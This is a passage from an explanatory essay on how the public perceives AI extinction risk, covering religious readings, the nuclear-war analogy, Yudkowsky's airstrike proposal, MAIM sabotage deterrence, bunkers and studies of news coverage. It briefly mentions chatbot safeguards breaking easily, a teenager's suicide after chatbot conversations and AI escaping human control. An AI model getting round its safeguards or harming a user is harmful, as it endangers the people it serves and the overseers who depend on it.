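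The deaths are evidence that the community's intense style of reasoning can go terribly wrong in a small, isolated group, but they are poor evidence about everyone who fears AI. The group had broken with the mainstream years earlier, and the known victims were not AI researchers or executives. A cult in the ordinary sense has a leader whom members obey and is hard to leave. Hinton, Bengio and the lawyers who wrote Anthropic's prospectus don't share a leader, and some of them disagree about what to do.

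The calm way researchers talk about extinction also contributes to the label. Wennerberg is willing to believe safety researchers are sincere, but finds their calm bizarre. When Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, announced the danger of extinction, his tone reminded Wennerberg of a "fun little factoid". Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, wrote a long post full of qualifications and buried in it a 20% chance of being dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage within a year. Wennerberg thinks most people who believed such things would go out of their minds.

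Members of the protest group Stop AI, who have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, behave more as Wennerberg expects. He finds them easier to believe but "a little bit mad". People who fear extinction therefore seem insincere or eerily detached if they stay calm, but seem to belong to a cult if they panic.

### The Antichrist, the beast and the Pope

Some people deliberately apply religion to AI. The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025. According to recordings The Washington Post reviewed, he said the Antichrist of this century would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", and named Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. Thiel was once an important donor to Yudkowsky's institute.

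Thiel argues that a tyrant could take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and then offering to prevent it. He likes to quote the New Testament's warning that sudden destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety". His argument resembles the claim that AI warnings are a pretext for global control, but it doesn't assume that the people giving them are lying. He accepts that technology can be dangerous but thinks a world government strong enough to stop it would be more dangerous. Someone who isn't religious could make the same judgment. Invoking the Antichrist also suggests that whoever asks for safety is on the side of evil, and no evidence about AI could count against that.

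Other Christians who read current events as signs of the end see AI itself as the villain. In Revelation 13, an image of the beast receives breath and speaks, and nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark. These readers see a match in talking machines and digital payment systems, as earlier readers did in barcodes and implanted microchips. They may agree with Yudkowsky that AI is a mortal threat, but they usually expect events to fulfil God's plan, so a treaty on superintelligence wouldn't address what they fear.

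Pope Leo XIV treats AI as something for which people are responsible, rather than as a sign of the end of the world. Soon after his election in May 2025, he said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the Industrial Revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. That month JD Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, suggested that the Pope could provide leadership on AI. Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October 2026, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, he told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles were already known. He said the world lacked institutions to put them into practice, especially international ones, which Thiel has come to fear.

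## The comparison with nuclear war

People who warn about AI usually compare it to nuclear war, and rarely to Revelation. Elon Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" in 2014, and the comparison became standard after 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its one-sentence statement on extinction.

### Why the statement was one sentence long

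The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in 22 words that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dealing with pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might make this easier and show how many experts shared the concern. The organisers therefore assumed that many experts held this belief but found it embarrassing to express. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The statement gives no date, probability or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

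Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories. They included Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors at Chinese universities, but none of Meta's leaders. Some signatories, such as Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, knew a great deal about nuclear weapons, so critics can't attribute the comparison to technologists' ignorance.

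The sentence is about priorities, and a government can make both measles and earthquakes a priority without thinking them equally likely or deadly. But the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Fortune reported a threat "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". The press release also compared AI researchers to physicists before the atomic bomb and cited cooperation against nuclear war as a model for AI, so readers saw several different comparisons on the same day.

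### Yudkowsky's airstrikes

Two months earlier, TIME had published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky that linked AI to nuclear war in a much more alarming way. Yudkowsky thought that an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 asked for too little, because he expected superhuman AI to kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs (the long computations that produce new models), with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

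According to Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that continued AI research. Futurism wrote that he wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase he hadn't used. A reporter raised the article at a White House briefing.

Yudkowsky replied within two days that he had meant conventional strikes. He said the nuclear risk was that the other country might retaliate, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. The article supports his account. Vice's headline is closer to what he wrote, since he did want governments to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Vice also argued that an American airstrike on a Chinese data center, or the reverse, would certainly start a war, and that it would then matter less who launched the first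 nuclear missile. Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Whether Yudkowsky's proposal is reasonable depends mostly on how likely extinction is without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enforcing the ban would prevent any AI catastrophe but carry a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. The expected death toll from the ban is 5% of the world's population. If AI would otherwise have a 95% chance of killing everyone, the ban is worth even this terrible risk. If the chance is 2%, the expected deaths from the ban exceed the lives it saves, at least among people alive today. Readers who didn't share his near-certainty about extinction could easily think he wanted a nuclear war just to stop chatbots.

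People use the nuclear comparison to make at least four different claims, and arguments online often run them together.

### AI as a danger of similar size

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz's 2025 review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, found that many justify the comparison by the size of the possible harm. Nuclear weapons are the best-known precedent for a technology that could destroy civilisation. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison understates the danger, because some people would probably survive a nuclear war.

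The bombings of August 1945 showed that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, whereas extinction by AI is a forecast. Hatz reports that governments have nothing like the shared understanding of AI's dangers that followed Hiroshima. Vice made the same objection more bluntly, saying that nuclear weapons exist now and AGI might never come.

The years before the atomic bomb was built might be a better parallel, because the bomb was also only a forecast then. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, according to a well-known account, Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release that power. Szilard later urged other physicists to keep their fission research secret, with limited success. But once fission had been discovered, physicists could measure how many neutrons it released and estimate how much uranium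 a bomb would need. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate how capable a system must be before people lose control of it.

In the newsletter *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, Hopkins (2026), who remembers Cold War drills, argues that AI is worse than the bomb because a warhead stays inert until a person turns a key, it doesn't become more capable by itself, and no company was competing to sell it to the public. Hopkins still thinks AI is the easier problem, because a few American companies lead the field and their researchers share a language, a labour market and a website. This view has some support. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of rival AI companies had jointly asked the US government to help pace AI progress. Soviet and American missile engineers never made a similar joint request. But Hopkins leaves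 out the Chinese companies, whose models are only some months behind.

The comparison also sounds strange because AI has everyday benefits. A person who has used a chatbot to write a cover letter will struggle to think of it as something like a nuclear weapon. Civilian nuclear power is a closer comparison because it has everyday benefits too, but people don't use reactors directly, as they do AI on their phones.

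### A Manhattan Project, or a race with China

The US government funded the Manhattan Project, owned its factories and was its only customer. Today's leading AI companies are private businesses that raise money from investors and sell their products to the public. A president could have cancelled the bomb by order, but would need new laws, or a very loose reading of existing ones, to stop the development of superintelligence.

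Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that a leading AI project would leak too. Rivals would then stay close behind, so a company that planned to solve safety just before building a dangerous system would have very little time to do it.

Most scholars in Hatz's review don't think AI competition as a whole is an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. There could still be an arms race in military uses of AI. Competition over AI can also resemble the Cold War without being mainly about weapons, since each side may speed up for fear that the other will succeed first. In one model in the review, by Stafford and colleagues, better safety research can even increase the danger because it encourages competitors to release immature systems sooner, and close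 races are especially risky.

China may not be racing the United States to build AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the goal of China's AI community in the way it is in Silicon Valley. The first country to build AGI also wouldn't automatically dominate the other, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military power. But a mistaken belief in a race can be enough to start one. During the Second World War, American scientists feared a German atomic bomb that turned out to be nowhere near completion.

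Talk of an arms race also turns the extinction warning into an argument for building AI first. Someone who hears that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war may conclude that nobody should build it, or that America should build it before China does. Yudkowsky saw the problem and wrote that "anyone talking of arms races is a fool". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the idea of an arms race weakens international coordination. China supports general principles of responsible development but warns against rules that might restrict its own progress.

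### AI as a cause of nuclear war

Besides being compared to nuclear war, AI could cause one, even without superintelligence. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automated system might have passed the warning on or acted on it. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

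AI could also make nuclear states less confident that their own weapons would survive an attack, for example by helping a rival find their submarines. Or one country might attack because it thinks another is about to build AGI. A person can fear such a war without believing that machines will ever have goals of their own. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes a separate survey question on the chance that an AI arms race leads to direct military conflict between the US and China.

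CNAS recommends that the US run a "scenario exercise" on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, discussed strikes on Chinese data centers as one option, alongside diplomacy, espionage and cyberattacks, and told officials to consider the risk of a general war. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, described the strikes as a proposal. On one left-wing forum, commenters thought Washington was ready to fight a real war over an imaginary technology, and one joked about a "magic bean gap". They feared world war but not AGI, so a program that searched for posts mentioning both could easily misclassify them.

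X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres* (2026) reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that a third commercial data center, in Bahrain, was also hit. The attacks were part of Iran's war with the US, not an attempt to prevent superintelligence.

### Treaties for AI

In 1946 the US presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. It would have given an international body control of the materials for atomic bombs and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much more successful, partly because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. Countries that are behind in AI may be as suspicious as the Soviet Union was if the US proposes to freeze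 every country's AI development at its current level.

Proposals for an AI agency are often based on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons. But uranium is physical and radioactive, while anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it in minutes. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test on the other side of the world, but a dangerous training run may look much like any other heavy computing from outside a data center.

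Several researchers therefore want inspectors to count advanced chips instead. Only a few companies can make these chips, so governments could track where they go. One of the works Hatz reviews argues that this could make AI agreements about as easy to check as some nuclear ones, if governments prepare the methods in advance. Chips are still harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them does nothing about a dangerous model that someone has already released. Unlike warheads, chips also have many harmless civilian uses, so a strict limit would burden hospitals and film studios.

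Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite such differences. Learning why an inspection agency would fail is useful, and equally radical proposals for AI are easier to discuss because statesmen seriously considered the Baruch Plan. This is persuasive up to a point, but Hatz selected works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so scholars who thought the comparison worthless were unlikely to be included.

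### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a more respectable idea related to the airstrikes Yudkowsky had suggested. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They modelled MAIM on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would attack if the other could always destroy it in return.

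Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country that sees its rival approaching superintelligence must fear that the rival will dominate it, or lose control of the machine and endanger everyone. It therefore has a strong reason to sabotage the project, first by covert means or cyberattack and, if those fail, by bombing the data centers. If each country knows that the other will sabotage its project, neither gains by rushing ahead. For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which they think would provoke China.

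Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires a country to detect that a rival is about to build superintelligence, whereas mutual assured destruction only requires it to detect that it has been attacked. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the MAIM proposal understates how hard this is, and the Modern War Institute at West Point also lists the difficulty among the limits of the nuclear analogy.

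In a hypothetical example, a spy agency watches 50 large training runs, one of which is dangerous. The agency has a 90% chance of recognising the dangerous run and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about each of the others. On average it will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so about five alarms in six will be false. A government that bombed a data center after every alarm would soon start a war because of a false one.

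*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that if companies learn to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, the only threat left would be a missile attack, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They argue that the urge to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone names it, and that the task is to make the situation stable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), at the research organisation RAND, draw a different lesson from the Cold War. They want the US to make its AI industry resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI, so that being second would be survivable and there would be less reason to strike first.

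The idea of bombing a data center made Yudkowsky look unhinged when he raised it, but about two years later strategists were discussing it. The proposals differ, since he wanted a worldwide ban and MAIM relies on rivalry between states. But part of the change surely came from who was speaking and how. MAIM used the defence term "kinetic attack", while Yudkowsky's article included an email about his partner's daughter losing a tooth.

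### Whether the comparison persuades anyone

No published experiment appears to have tested whether comparing AI to nuclear war changes support for AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* calls acronyms like MAIM "undeniably effective" at capturing the public, but does not measure their effect. A proper test would give random groups the same warning with and without the nuclear comparison, then ask what they believe, which policies they support and whether they think the speaker is a crank. The comparison might well affect these answers differently, since someone could find it ridiculous and still support safety tests.

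A little anecdotal evidence supports that. After the TIME article appeared, one supporter of effective altruism showed it to four friends who didn't work on AI. They were open to its ideas, and one who found it overwrought still wanted safeguards. Four friends of one person can't represent TIME's readers, and other supporters worried that the article would damage their credibility.

### Bunkers

The comparison with nuclear war also extends to bunkers. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) report in *Fortune* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues they would need protection once they had created AGI. He said they would have a bunker, though entering it was "going to be optional". The story comes from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

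*Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) describes Sam Altman's supplies as resources for an "AI-inflicted armageddon". The supplies, which Altman listed to The New Yorker in 2016, included antibiotics, gas masks and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. They would be useful in a pandemic or a nuclear war, but not against a superintelligence.

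The blog post *Billionaire Bunkers* (2026) goes further and describes men who privately give AI a one-in-ten chance of destroying civilisation and spend their evenings designing shelters from it. Its first example is Mark Zuckerberg's estate in Hawaii, but Zuckerberg has publicly mocked fears of an AI takeover. According to the BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?*, he reportedly began work on the estate as early as 2014 and denies that it contains a doomsday bunker. By combining some researchers' probability estimates with Zuckerberg's estate, the post makes it look as if the whole industry secretly shares the same fear.

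Some people who work on AI safety are building shelters because of AI. Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), a Chinese repost of an article by the journalist Rob Price, describes a San Francisco-area researcher under the pseudonym Henry. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will threaten humanity's existence within a few years, and he donates a third of his income to AI safety groups. His shelter is a tent with air filters, kept at slightly raised pressure so that unfiltered air doesn't leak in. He expected it to cost less than $10,000, including three years' food. An entrepreneur sells a ready-made version for $39,000.

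Henry's tent is meant to keep out a pathogen made by an AI or by someone using one. It is a reasonable precaution against a disaster that ends and leaves survivors, but it wouldn't protect him from a hostile superintelligence, which could wait for him to come out. The person who shared the Chinese repost was prompted by a more immediate concern, a debate about whether people should have to pay into social security. The repost's title translates roughly as "They've stopped paying social security and plan to spend all their savings".

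## News coverage and its measured effect on readers

Most people who have heard that AI might cause human extinction probably learned it from the news or social media, not from Bostrom's book. A newspaper article can spread the warning even while calling it fringe. Critics complain that journalists give the idea far too much space. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public assesses risk, recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and that a week later The Washington Post traced the idea to "the fringes of tech culture".

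### How often the news mentions extinction

Extinction is a small part of AI news by the largest available count. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. They used an OpenAI model to identify the 16,312 articles that reported a harm or danger from AI and to sort the dangers into categories. An article could belong to more than one category.

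| Kind of risk | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category contains about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the collection. At that rate, someone who read one article about AI every day would see one in this category about once every five weeks.

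These figures are approximate. The existential category included AI-driven wars and cyber conflicts, which would not necessarily cause extinction. The model's sorting scored only 0.60 out of 1 for overall accuracy against human readers, although it recognised at least 70% of the existential items. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers with paywalls are probably under-represented.

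Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on harms, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a narrower study of six countries by the same team, looked at how American outlets described AI's failures and dangers. Right-wing outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-wing outlets were more likely to point out that ChatGPT's safeguards broke easily. This contrast is based on examples rather than a count, and less than 6% of the American articles came from right-wing outlets.

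The same right-wing outlets wrote most about the misuse of AI, which came up in 43% of their articles on harms. Some of them warned that the government would "make AI woke" or use it to remove conservative opinions from the internet. Left-wing outlets feared that AI would help spread far-right propaganda. A regular reader of either kind could easily come to see extinction warnings as another partisan complaint about technology.

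### Alarming headlines and business news

Critics can find better support in a study of British headlines. Roe and Perkins examined headlines about AI from the first five months of 2023 and put 248 of them (37%) in the largest category, "impending danger", according to Horváthová's London School of Economics dissertation, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (2025). A headline can warn of danger without meaning extinction, so the 37% isn't directly comparable with the 7.2%.

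The two results can both be right. Those five months included the open letter calling for a pause in AI development and Hinton's departure from Google, whereas the 27-country study covered almost three years. Headlines also tend to be more alarming than the articles under them, so people who see only the headlines may get a more frightening version of the news than people who read the articles.

Before ChatGPT, journalists mostly treated AI as a business story. Horváthová cites an analysis that found business and economic themes dominated AI coverage in major American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Brennen and colleagues found that more than half of British articles about AI in the first eight months of 2018 were about products. A third of the sources in those articles came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. But Anthis and colleagues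 mention a study of 30 years of The New York Times that found increasing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hopes for healthcare.

News articles about extinction itself were rare. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to make the public aware of such risks, counted seven articles about AI and existential risk in the Netherlands' national print media in 2021. It placed two more and reported a 29% increase.

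Doom therefore does not dominate most AI news articles, though it came closer to dominating British headlines in the spring of 2023. The amount of coverage of existential risk also changes quickly. Noah Wilson, who ran a small study of how people respond to the warnings, complained that the subject had "mostly dropped out of major media conversations" in the couple of years after the extinction statement. It returned to the headlines in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but no comparable count seems to cover that period.

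### Five newspaper articles read closely

Horváthová studied how journalists present the danger, which a count of articles can't show. A search of British newspapers from ChatGPT's release to 30 May 2023 found 196 relevant articles in 33 newspapers. Most of the articles mentioned existential risk only in passing. Horváthová chose five for critical discourse analysis, a close reading of a text's wording to determine whose interests it serves.

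The most alarming article was a long piece in the Daily Mail, which asked, "Are we creating a monster that will enslave rather than serve us?" It retold the paperclip story, quoted Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and complained that ChatGPT was biased towards Joe Biden. The Independent's short report on the extinction statement repeated the comparison with nuclear war and quoted several signatories without questioning their motives. An essay in The Guardian called the danger "silly" and a distraction, and suggested that predicting doom was a form of advertising. Two Oxford academics argued in The Times that people were still in control, and a Scottish newspaper briefly mentioned the "existential threat" before discussing disinformation and the local life-sciences industry.

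The journalists wrote little about how AI might kill everyone. They typically reported that an influential person had said it might, then moved on to jobs, China or regulation. This could help explain why the warning sounds like a fringe belief to many readers. They learn that Hinton or Musk is afraid but not why, so they can judge the warning only by whether they trust the person who gave it.

Nearly all the people quoted were men from rich countries, and many had a stake in AI. Horváthová considers this reliance on industry insiders a form of regulatory capture. The articles are good evidence of whom journalists quote, but not of who controls AI regulation.

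Horváthová's dissertation concludes that newspapers don't often refer to science fiction directly, though its title suggests a larger role. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, however, blamed Hollywood and science-fiction writers for the dominant stories about AI. Of the five articles, only the sceptical essay in The Guardian used *Star Trek* and *Terminator 2* for comparison, so film references can also be used to mock the warning. None of these studies counted pictures, and it isn't known how many articles about extinction include one of a Terminator-style robot.

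Five articles can't represent 196, let alone the whole British press, and Horváthová selected them partly by judgement. The search ended on the day the Center for AI Safety released its statement, so it missed most of the response. Horváthová also admits to being left-wing and opposed to talk of a distant apocalypse. The dissertation argues that effective altruism's influence is hidden in the coverage, but weakens that argument by wrongly naming Nick Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute. A reader with different politics might have noticed, for example, that only one of the five articles said AI development should stop.

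### Whether extinction headlines reduce other worries

If the distraction argument holds for individual readers, people who have just read about extinction should care less about the harms AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

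The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. The second read five about AI's present harms, such as bias, the third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the material would differ between groups in topic but not in writing quality.

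Participants then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely this was within ten years, and how great the impact would be. The table shows the estimated effect of the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The correction is needed because dozens of tests will produce some striking results by chance.

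| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36* (May) | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42* (May) | +0.11* |

The extinction headlines made people slightly more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. An effect of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step on the response scale. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose a little.

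The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which only just missed significance after the correction. It is the project's best evidence for the distraction argument, but it didn't reappear in the larger June experiment. The June figures are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the 10-point questions about present harms, so any distraction effect of this kind would be small.

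In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of both about equally. This is odd, since losing control of civilisation ought to be worse than a biased hiring program. Perhaps many participants gave any serious harm a high score, or didn't take the catastrophes literally.

Ratings are also a weak test of whether one risk distracts people from others, because people can rate every risk highly. A politician with limited time for AI policy has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks in their first two experiments, but their article's conclusion is based on the ratings.

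*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, took the result to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It also noted that Hoes had announced the paper with a reference to "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had probably ran against this result. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction among individual readers but leave open whether extinction talk diverts research money, expert time or regulators' attention.

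### Before and after one article

The Existential Risk Observatory found much larger effects with a much weaker design. Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 people, in ten groups of 50, in December 2022 for *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger.

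In a study by Georgiadis, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they read an article or watched a video. Participants also listed the three most likely causes of extinction. Afterward, 40% of them added AI to the list or moved it up, and this share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on what they had seen. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

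In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans and added a question about how concerned they were, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives the average changes reported in its *AI x-risk in the news*.

| Item | Estimated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | +11 | +1.3 |
| CNN | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC | +9 | +1.3 |
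| The Economist | About +8 | +1.5 |
| Fox News video | About +8 | +0.7 |
| Fox News article | About +4 | +0.9 |
| TIME, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | About +4 | +1.3 |

Yudkowsky's article, presumably the one proposing airstrikes on data centers, raised readers' estimates of extinction risk the most. In this small test, then, it didn't put readers off on average. The other TIME article was one of the two least effective by the same measure, although Barten, who helped write it, runs the observatory that conducted the test.

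The observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and TIME, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. But the items also differed in length, content and speakers. A researcher would have to show people the same article under different logos to isolate the effect of trust.

A more basic problem is that these tests had no control group. Someone who is asked what might wipe out humanity, reads an article about AI, and is then asked again can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Some people would also have changed their answers after reading about an unrelated subject. The scoring made this worse because it counted a higher answer as a success and grouped a lower one with no change, so random changes could only raise the number of successes.

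The groups were also small. The Economist item raised awareness in 52% of its group and the Fox News items in about 30%, but a difference between two groups of 50 has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. A commenter on the summary of Georgiadis's paper warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific, but balanced their samples by ideology and gender.

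Wilson's pilot study relied even more on participants' own judgement. After reading a three-minute article about superintelligence, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. People aren't very good at judging how much an article has changed their minds, and they may report a change out of politeness.

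### Fear, credibility and children

Frightening people may not be the best way to win their support for a policy. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans for an Oxford master's dissertation. Fear and the credibility of the message did the most to make people think the risk was high, but support for regulation seemed to depend more on whether people thought it would work. This fits a common reaction to the warnings, in which people are frightened but do nothing because nothing seems likely to help.

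Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about topics other than extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examines which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025, the study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages in each. A message that participants picked as most and least compelling equally often would score about zero.

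Jobs scored highest on average, followed closely by children, and existential risk came last. This ranking varied between groups, although the abstract describes it as true "across all demographics". Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. Weapons of mass destruction did best among the oldest participants and Trump voters.

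Participants had to choose between messages, so the results can rank the messages but can't show whether any of them works. Even if all 18 were persuasive, one theme would still come last. Participants said which message would move them to act, but nobody checked whether they acted. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can lower a theme's score a lot. The mental health theme scored badly mainly because of a single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero.

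Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives. These ideas are established in psychology, but the researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas explain reactions to AI. Their search data fit the third idea. Global searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly, from a very low base, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement. News of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot produced a much bigger rise in searches for "AI suicide" in August 2025.

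Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously. They propose campaigning on jobs and children to win safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which might also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign could produce only age limits for chatbots. It could also backfire, because people who already suspect a hidden agenda behind AI safety could point to a published strategy for using worries about children to get rules that also serve another purpose. The strategy isn't secret, and Trippenbach and colleagues may care about children as well as catastrophe, but campaigners would be wise to say openly that they care about both.

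No experiment seems to have tested how ridicule affects people's responses to extinction warnings. Researchers could easily show people a warning with either mocking or serious replies underneath, then ask whether they believe it and whether they would share it under their own names. Mockery might make people keep quiet without changing their beliefs, which would help explain how a fairly common worry can look like a fringe one.

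### From one article to months of scrolling

Nearly all these experiments measured people's opinions within minutes of reading, when participants still remembered the article clearly and hadn't yet heard counterarguments or returned to their everyday concerns. A better design would include a control group and ask everyone again several weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory has cited research on newspaper opinion pieces in which about half of the changes in opinion lasted, but that research wasn't about AI. The effects of extinction warnings could fade faster or last for years.

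Averages can also hide opposite reactions. Suppose that 60 out of 100 readers become more worried by one point, while the other 40 decide it's all hype and become less worried by one and a half points. The average change is zero, although every reader became more or less worried. In a milder case from the observatory's data, the average estimate of extinction risk rose more than the median (the middle person's answer) for CNN, both Fox News items and one of the TIME articles, probably because a few people raised their estimates enormously. These people may be the ones who go on to post about AI every day, and the average reveals very little about them.

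In both the content analyses and the experiments, extinction ranks well behind more familiar dangers. Journalists write much more about jobs, deception and discrimination, and readers think AI is more likely to cause such harms. But journalists also write about what already worries their readers, and both groups can encounter deepfakes and job losses firsthand, so this similarity doesn't show that the news decides what people worry about.

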